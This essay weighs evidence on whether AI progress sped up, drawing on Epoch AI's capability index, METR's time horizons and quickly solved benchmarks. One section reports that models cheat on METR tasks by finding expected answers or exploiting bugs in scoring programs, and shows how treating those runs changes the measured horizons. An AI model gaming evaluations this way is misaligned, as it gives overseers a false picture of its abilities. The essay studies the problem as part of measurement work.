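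A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable numbers (the date of the bend and the second slope). Epoch therefore compared the two on AIC and BIC, standard criteria that combine the size of the errors with a penalty for every adjustable number, so that lower scores are better. The bent line scored lower on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC, which has the heavier penalty. The AIC gap corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, and the BIC gap to a little under 6 to 1. When Epoch resampled the 17 points at random 2,000 times, the bent line had the better score about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. This is good but not overwhelming evidence for a bend.

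The size and date of the bend are much less certain than its existence. Epoch's 90% intervals range from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

The earliest scores are the weakest part of the data. Few of today's benchmarks existed in 2022, so Epoch AI accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark results, and it tells newsletter readers to treat those estimates with caution. The estimates affect the slope, because "eight points a year" is an average over three very different stretches. In the extended data, the record rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, then gained 7 points over the next year and less than one point in the year after GPT-4. Epoch says its conclusions do not change substantially without the early data. Leaving it out should sharpen the contrast between the periods before and after the bend,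 because the earlier period would then consist mostly of the nearly flat year after GPT-4.

GPT-4's long lead explains that flat year. It topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long. A series that starts with an exceptionally strong model will look slow at first, regardless of how fast the industry is progressing. Some of the apparent speed-up after April 2024 may therefore be other developers catching up with GPT-4 and then passing it.

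Epoch also compared its bent line only with a straight line, not with a smooth curve. The bent line could fit better because there was a sudden break or because progress had been speeding up gradually all along.

### A forecasting contest between eight curves

The study that Epoch AI published in April 2026 filled this gap, using four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch built the other two by applying item response theory to individual questions. One was a mathematics index based on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the site MathArena, and the other was an index based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2.

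It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers adjusted to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, with a bend if BIC favours it | Constant, or one change |
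| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same factor every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict poorly, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the end of the data. Epoch scored each curve by its root mean square error, √(average of (predicted − actual)²), over the six months after the last fitted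 point. It chose this six-month period in advance as a compromise, since a shorter one is hardly a forecast and a longer one leaves too few forecasts to check.

On three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), curves with acceleration forecast better than a single straight line. The best curve across the three was the reasoning split, which had a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. The broad result also held when Epoch replaced record-setting models with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best.

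The three confirmations are not fully independent, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME are included in both the mathematics index and the ECI, and many of the same models appear in all three series. The split also has an advantage over the other curves because the analyst specifies which models are reasoning models. That information is legitimate, but someone forecasting in the summer of 2024 would not have had it.

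Separating reasoning models from the others helps explain why the first test put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. That test required its two line segments to meet, so it could not represent a jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI published updated separate lines for the two kinds of model. In September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for the others at about 132.6. The line for reasoning models is steeper and, if extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024. A method that has to fit a jump as a bend will therefore place the bend too early, so the April date does not show that the speed-up began before reasoning models.

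But reasoning models may not explain all of the speedup. In the same table, the best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points to 137.6 between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch calls the division imperfect because several related changes came within a few months of one another: more reinforcement learning, more compute spent on each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. Non-reasoning models may have gained from some of these changes too.

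### Why several curves fit, and on which tasks

The reasoning split had the best forecasts overall, but on each measure several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact form of the acceleration. To identify these curves, Epoch removed one observation at a time (or a tenth of the series, for daily data) and ranked the curves again. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best.

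The data cannot distinguish a sudden speed-up from a gradual one, as a made-up example shows. If an index rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more, the quadratic y = 4.5t + 1.75t² passes through the same points at the start, the middle and the end. Here y is the total gain after t years.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
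| Bent line | 0 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 6.25 | 16 | 29.25 | 46 | 66.25 | 90 |

During the first four years, the curves are never more than 1.75 points apart. The 90% interval for a single recent model is usually wider than that, at two or three points either way. Six months after the data end, the gap is still only about two points, so a six-month forecasting test can barely distinguish the curves. Two years after the data end, the gap is 14 points, nearly a year of progress at the faster rate. People who agree about the past can therefore disagree about 2028, and when a chart extends an exponential or hyperbolic curve into the future, most of its dramatic effect comes from the choice of curve, which the data don't settle.

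The acceleration may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these fields, where most tasks are verifiable. Progress may have sped up less, or not at all, in work that is harder to check, such as business plans or historical research.

WeirdML doesn't fit this explanation well, because its problems are verifiable too. Models submit working code, and a computer scores the accuracy of the result. If easy checking were enough to speed up progress, WeirdML scores should have accelerated with the others. Epoch suggests that recent training neglected WeirdML's unusual conditions. If so, the acceleration would be even narrower, limited to tasks that resemble the ones developers train on. But the short record of scores from before reasoning models explains the exception equally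 well, and one exception isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Checking the slopes by hand

Dividing the gain in published scores between two models by the years between their releases gives a rough slope. From o1-mini to GPT-5, it is (150.0 − 136.6) / 0.90, or about 15 points a year. The scores for the first four models below come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it a score of 166.

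| From | To | Years between | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 1.27 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | o1-mini (136.6) | 0.23 | 6.6 | 29 |
| o1-mini (136.6) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 0.90 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 1.07 | 16 | 15 |

The public record up to September 2026 looks like a slow period, a step, and then a steady climb at a higher rate than before. The last two rows matter for anyone who expects the pace to keep rising. The slope hardly changed between these two intervals, whereas it would have grown by about 3.5 points a year under the quadratic in the example above. Epoch reaches a similar result by fitting lines to all the record-setting models, which gives slopes of 14 points a year for 13 reasoning models and 6 for 10 non-reasoning ones.

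A slope between two models is only an average, and errors in either score affect it. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the first slope in the table could be anything from zero to about 7 points a year. The choice of endpoints can matter even more. Claude 3 Opus scored almost the same as GPT-4 but came out nearly a year later, and starting from it raises the slope to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 points a year to 11. A skeptic can therefore start from Claude 3 Opus to argue that nothing changed in 2024, while an optimist can start from GPT-4. Fitting a line through many models reduces this freedom but does not remove it.

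The leading model also depends on the subject. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The slope from GPT-5 to Astra therefore describes the frontier in general, and measuring progress in programming alone would require following a different model.

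Even a steady trend has stretches that look like a change of pace. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and no model in Epoch's table beat it in July or August. By the end of August, the record was nearly three points below the fitted line. Someone could have concluded then that progress had slowed, but Astra's score would have proved them wrong within days.

### One-time gain or repeatable speed-up

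Skeptics can accept that progress sped up in 2024 and still deny that it tends to accelerate. In their view, developers found a new method, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and could scale it up quickly because they had hardly used it before. Suppose pre-training a model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total only from 101 to 110. Doing it again raises the total to 200, which is a large increase but still feasible. A third time raises it to 1,100. If each tenfold increase adds about the same number of index points, progress will be fast while reinforcement learning is a small share of the compute and will slow down once it takes up most of it.

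Some evidence suggests that this happened. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, three months later, it put the figure between 10% and 100%. These estimates are rough, and the upper one comes from a slide at a product launch, but they suggest that the period when reinforcement learning could be expanded at little extra cost was ending by the middle of 2025.

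If so, the slope should have started to fall by now, but between GPT-5 and Astra the index rose as fast as it had in the year before. A skeptic can reply that total budgets grew enough to hide the effect, or that developers found other improvements. If budgets hid the effect, the slowdown will still come when the money runs short. A skeptic who credits other improvements concedes much of the optimists' case, because optimists expect developers to keep finding them.

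Optimists take 2024 as proof that the pace can change. Kurzweil had long argued that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits, and reasoning models appeared just as many people were saying that pre-training had stopped producing gains. A forecast that simply extended the earlier slope would have been far too low by 2026. But one change of slope is little evidence of how often such changes happen, and it does not establish that the next one will be upward.

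The acceleration in 2024 is also not evidence of recursive self-improvement. In METR's data, as Epoch reproduces it, the best models of April 2024 had 50% time horizons of less than ten minutes. These models could save a programmer some typing, but they could hardly have nearly doubled the pace of a whole industry. People found and scaled up the new methods. The episode supports the claim that AI progress can accelerate, but it doesn't test whether recursive self-improvement, the mechanism optimists favour, can cause the acceleration.

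### Whether Claude Mythos was a jump

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous for general release. Mythos scored well above the trend line through earlier Claude models on the company's own version of the index, whose scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Many optimists took this as the start of a faster trend, but Marcus thought Mythos was close to the existing trend. Naam also found a smaller gain after using a Claude model to convert Anthropic's figures to the public scale, although the score for at least one older model on his chart doesn't match the published value.

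The public record allows a better test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards that make general release possible. Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June and scored 162.5. Epoch's line for reasoning models was at 161.9 that day, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 in April.

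Measured against the whole industry, Marcus's description holds up even if Mythos is dated to April, when it already existed, rather than to June, which could hide the jump. If the April model was as capable as Fable 5, which is probably generous, it would have been three points above Epoch's line, which was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement. That would make it about two and a half months early, but still within the 90% range for a new record at that date, which ran up to about 164.

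Fable 5 was a jump relative to Anthropic's own earlier models. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, the company's main line rose from 150.0 to 157.7, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 158 by 9 June. Fable 5 scored more than four points higher, which put it roughly three months ahead of the trend. Because Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the index, a jump for the company could still be an ordinary step for the frontier.

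A larger model is a plausible cause. Leaked material described Mythos as part of a new tier above Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that its training took about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that bigger or better pre-training explained much of the gain. Anthropic credited human research and ruled out significant help from AI, but kept the details secret. Later Opus scores fit the idea that size helped. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old trend, and Opus 5 reached 161.6 in late July, only slightly above the Opus trend. Opus 5 thus matched Fable 5 about six weeks after Fable 5's release. If size was the cause, it gave Anthropic a head start of a few months, and repeating the effect would take another increase in size. Without figures for the training compute, the role of size remains an inference from the pattern of scores.

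### The record of November 2026

The best evidence in the public scores for a second speed-up is the score of Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 174, five points above Astra's previous record and higher than the trend predicted. They caution that this is "just one data point".

Epoch's trend line, fitted before Astra, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the very top of that range. If the pace had not changed, a record at least that high would occur about one time in twenty. On the old trend, the frontier would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027, about five months after Fable 5.2 did.

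But Epoch changed its statistical method between drawing the line and publishing the score. The new method is Bayesian, so it calculates a range of plausible capabilities for each model and weights them by probability. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. But Astra's score is 166 in Lee's account and 169 in theirs, a change that could come from the new method or from new benchmark results. That difference alone would raise the rate of increase between GPT-5 and Astra from 15 points a year to nearly 18, assuming that GPT-5's score is still 150.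 If the revision raised Fable 5.2's score as much as Astra's, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the old scale, well within the range.

The scores at the top are also the hardest to estimate. On a logistic curve, only infinite capability produces a score of exactly 100%, so an analyst has to replace a perfect score with something slightly lower. The choice of replacement matters because 99% corresponds to log odds of 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. It is likely to affect the newest models most, because they have the largest number of perfect scores.

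The next important release was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, later in November. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, kept its lead on a different composite index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis. At the setting below that, the leading models were tied. One strong model followed by a near-tie is compatible with either a faster trend or a lucky high point on the old one.

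By the spring of 2027, it should be easy to tell whether Fable 5.2 was a high point on a steady trend or the pace has doubled to 28 points a year since Astra. If the trend is steady, new records should be rare or small for several months, and the frontier should still be near 174 in mid-April. If the pace has doubled, the frontier should be at about 186 by then. That 12-point gap is much larger than the uncertainty in any recent score or any plausible effect of the change in method.

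## Reading the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The ECI combines benchmarks from many teams, whereas METR runs its own set of tasks, so the time horizon is a partly separate measure of the pace of progress. Since March 2025, METR has published doubling times ranging from seven months to less than three months. Some of this fall reflects faster progress, and some comes from changes in the tasks and in the start date used to fit the trend. For the newest models, changing the scoring rule alone can make stalled progress look like extremely rapid growth.

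### The estimates up to March 2026

METR published its first estimate in March 2025. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and added that the trend might have sped up in 2024. They also tried a straight line, in which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes each year, and a hyperbola, in which the pace keeps rising without limit. Steady exponential growth fitted the data up to then much better than either.

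In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the tasks and called the result Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times were as follows, with METR's uncertainty ranges where available.

| Period of the fit | Old tasks | New tasks |
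|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so its "new" figure for the whole period is partly based on their old values. METR also says progress since 2023 is 20% faster on the new tasks, but 20% is roughly how much the doubling time fell. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

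In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. This has little effect on the estimated pace of progress. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and a doubling time of 89 days gives about eight doublings in two years. Removing a third of a doubling from the end of that period would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days.

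### The case that the doubling time has shortened

Optimists can point to either column of the table. On both the old tasks and the new ones, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is fitted from a later start date. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold. This comparison understates the change, because the average since 2019 includes the years of faster growth.

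Skeptics can instead read across the rows to argue that a change in the tasks can look like a change in the pace of progress. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 because METR changed the tasks, though the models were largely the same. METR itself thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Calculating the doubling time between two models shows how. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version in November 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The last column gives the horizon Opus 4.5 would have had if the horizon had kept doubling at the old pace of once every 196 days from the starting model.

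| Starting model | Tasks | Its horizon | Opus 4.5 | Doubling time | Opus 4.5 at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Old | 5.4 min | 289 min | 172 days | 177 min |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | New | 3.5 min | 320 min | 151 days | 114 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Old | 8.5 min | 289 min | 147 days | 120 min |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | New | 3.6 min | 320 min | 116 days | 51 min |

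Starting the comparison eight months later makes progress look faster because GPT-4 barely improved in that time, and the same flat year affects the ECI. METR's change of tasks has an effect of similar size, nearly all of it because GPT-4 scores lower on the new tasks. In the November comparison, the new tasks add 1.4 doublings to the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. GPT-4's lower score accounts for 1.2 of them, and Opus 4.5's higher score accounts for the rest.

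METR switched testing software at the same time, which can change the results even on identical tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the switch, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR attributes only a small share of its revisions to the software.

The best reply to the skeptics is that METR's doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 on the old tasks alone, so a change of task set can't explain that drop. But the old tasks give such a wide range for Opus 4.5, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, that it includes both of the old-pace predictions in the table (177 and 120 minutes). On the new tasks, the range is 170 to 729 minutes, and both predictions for those tasks fall below it. The one that starts from GPT-4 would fall within the range if GPT-4's true horizon in March 2023 was 6.9 minutes, the top of METR's range for that model, because the old pace would then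 have brought Opus 4.5 to about 225 minutes.

The case for a shorter doubling time is good, and the new tasks have strengthened it, though by less than "from seven months to three" suggests. Keeping the tasks fixed doesn't address Lewis's suspicion that the same improvement has a larger effect on long tasks than on short ones, a problem that could affect both columns.

### Few long tasks and estimated human times

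The chart rose fastest in early 2026. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 12 hours, up from just under five, a rate of one doubling every eight weeks. But METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

The range is so wide because a logistic curve needs both successes and failures to locate its midpoint, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artifact. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12 hours literally either, but the result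 convinced her that her January forecast for the end of the year was too low.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart also lacked some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes an estimate only when it has the capacity and can stand behind the number, so a missing estimate doesn't indicate that a model was weak.

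Human times are another source of error. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, has them attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This is expensive for long tasks, and in the January set METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own peers.

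Most such errors have much less effect on the pace than on the level. Suppose everyone METR hired was twice as slow as a typical expert. Every task would then look twice as long and every horizon would be twice too high, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by running METR's analysis again with uncertain human times in place of exact ones. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were far less stable:

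- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages leave out the people who gave up or got the task wrong.
- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two testers moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, its times for long tasks are too short and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it. If METR instead overestimated the times for long tasks, the horizon has grown more slowly than the chart shows, but only very large overestimates would bring growth back down to the old pace. On the new tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would have to be three to six times too high, depending on which version of GPT-4 one starts from.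 Errors of that size are conceivable for tasks that nobody has timed, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about five hours, and METR relies less on guesses for tasks of that length.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR obtained three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a bug in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people then review the suspicious ones.

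Counting cheating runs as failures gives the lowest possible horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between. This choice greatly changes the apparent pace of progress. The next table compares Sol with Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours and came out between four and five months before METR's June figures.

| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings since Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
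|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | −0.1 | None, a slight decline |
| 71 hours | 2.6 | Under 2 months |
| 270 hours | 4.5 | About 1 month |

METR considered none of the figures robust, though a skeptic could cite the top row to claim that progress had stopped, and an optimist the bottom row to claim an intelligence explosion.

The scoring rule affects the time horizon this much because the success curve is shallow. For Opus 4.5, METR's published horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 (the quantity a in the formula for the time horizon). With that slope, if a model's success rate on 11-hour tasks rises from 50% to 75%, its 50% horizon rises from 11 hours to about 71. At 86%, the horizon would be about 270 hours. Reclassifying a quarter to a third of the runs on a few dozen long tasks is enough to produce increases this large.

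None of the three ways to handle cheating is obviously right. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out assumes that models cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. If they cheat mostly where they would otherwise fail, the remaining tasks are the easier ones and the estimated horizon is too high. Counting cheating as failure is the most useful rule for someone who wants finished work, provided METR applies it to every model on the chart. Even then, a more capable model could seem no better than its predecessors because it cheats more.

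### The dispute over the 50% bar

When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, many people reacted with alarm. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the chart requires a model to succeed only half the time, whereas the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability. He added that, despite some people's fears, METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure Mythos, which had plenty of room to improve at 80% success and more at 95%.

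The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models had at 80%. Extending the same curve would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes and the 99% horizon at seven seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations, not measurements, but they suggest that we can infer little from a five-hour horizon about work that has to be right nearly every time.

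METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would depend heavily on flaws in the tasks. If 2 tasks in every 100 are faulty, even a perfect model fails to reach 99%. METR also points out that a 50% success rate across tasks doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the objection only slightly, because users usually can't tell in advance which group a new task belongs to.

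The stricter 80% bar matters for the pace of progress only if it changes the slope of the trend. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and its values as of February 2026, before the correction, roughly support this.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes |
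| Doubling time, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 7.4 months | 8 months |
| Doubling time, GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | 4.4 months | 5.2 months |

Progress is slower at the 80% success threshold than at 50% in both periods, so the gap between the two horizons has widened. The 50% horizon was about six times as long as the 80% horizon for GPT-4 and is about fourteen times as long for Opus 4.6, which supports Marcus's worry about reliability. But the doubling time shortened by a similar proportion at both thresholds, so the acceleration did not result from choosing 50%. The data Marcus wants at 95% or 99% is still missing, and the 80% trend is only indirect evidence about progress at those levels.

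His remark about the room left at 80% is also useful in practice. METR has many tasks that take about an hour, with real human times, but a horizon of 12 hours or more depends on a few long tasks with estimated times. For recent models, the 80% figure is probably the better measure for detecting a change of pace, even for people who don't care about reliability.

### Longer tasks in the November update

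On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the nearly exhausted task set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and its full title also warns that they are getting harder to measure. The new set includes more open-ended work, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

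The new doubling time of about 110 days is about half that of the original trend, which supports the claim that progress is faster than it was before 2024. It gives much less support to the claim that the pace was still rising in 2026. It is longer than the 89 days that METR found in January for the period since 2024, nearly identical to the 109 days on the oldest task set, and shorter than January's 131 days for the period since 2023. One can therefore use METR's numbers to argue for a slowdown, no change or a further speed-up, depending on the comparison. The tasks differ each time, so none of these comparisons is strong, and the simplest reading is that the trend became faster and has since held roughly steady.

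Adding longer tasks gives the newest models something to fail at, so the curve has a midpoint again, but it also means METR has to estimate more of the human completion times. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on how they estimate difficulty. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles nearly seven times in two years. If METR's times for the longest tasks were double the true values, one of those doublings would be spurious and the true doubling time would be about 4.2 months, which is still a much faster pace than in the early 2020s.

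### Tasks that need judgment

The update's other addition responds to a long-standing complaint that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. The older tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Witkin lists further differences that METR's researchers had acknowledged: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and they rarely limit a model's resources or punish its mistakes. METR had also rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that these tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

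METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, but that the trend of improvement was fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison beyond software and reports similar exponential trends there, with very different absolute horizons. Both results suggest that the rate of improvement may generalise better than the level of performance. No task in the set was as messy as real research, however, so the results can't establish this for such work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are far shorter on OpenAI's and Google's own work.

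METR had begun testing judgment before November. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of its release in September, one of the five tasks was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which a clock and a score determine the winner. Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, for which no program can establish the right answer.

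In the November update, METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than humans. METR also asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers then scored. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, and a bad evaluation can look plausible until someone notices that it measures the wrong thing.

Press accounts of this second test give different impressions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR as grading newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being useful to a METR researcher.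 The first statement omits the improvement shown by METR's grades, but "borderline" is too weak a grade to support a claim that models can now do this work.

Models probably do worse on open-ended work than on coding because its results are hard to verify. It can take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing, which makes reinforcement learning hard to apply. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

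Optimists can answer that AI moved from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which is rapid progress in exactly the kind of work where skeptics expected AI to improve slowly. They may be right, but two grades a year apart are too few to show whether progress is speeding up, and no one knows how many doublings of the time horizon separate them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish.

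## Reading benchmarks that are quickly solved

Many optimists rely less on fitted trends than on benchmarks that the best models failed almost completely and then passed about a year later. The usual example is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems with definite answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set.

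ARC-AGI-3 was solved even faster. It puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, or 99.9% when run with different software.

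These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has stalled. They are much weaker evidence of acceleration, because several things besides the pace of progress affect how long a benchmark takes to solve.

### What determines how long a benchmark lasts

Suppose ability rises steadily and scores follow the logistic curve. For a score to rise from 5% to 95%, ability must then increase by (2 ln 19)/a, or about 5.9/a, where a is the benchmark's discrimination. If ability rises by three units a year, this takes about two years on a benchmark with a = 1, but only eight months on one with a = 3, whose questions are closer together in difficulty.

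A benchmark's starting score also affects how fast progress appears. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, consists of expert-written questions from many academic fields. Its designers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which partly explains why scores were below 10% at launch. Some questions probably qualified because a model that could have answered them happened to get them wrong, and later models could answer those without being much better.

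A benchmark can also stay unsolved for years because it is far beyond the models of its time. In the first ARC test, from 2019, models saw a few examples of a rule that transforms a coloured grid and had to apply the rule to a new grid. They did badly for about five years. ARC-AGI-2, a harder test of the same kind, followed in March 2025, when reasoning models already existed. These models scored in the single digits at first, but they needed less general progress to start improving than the models of 2019 had needed. If designers get better at making tests that are just too hard for the best current models, benchmarks will be solved sooner even if AI progresses at a constant pace.

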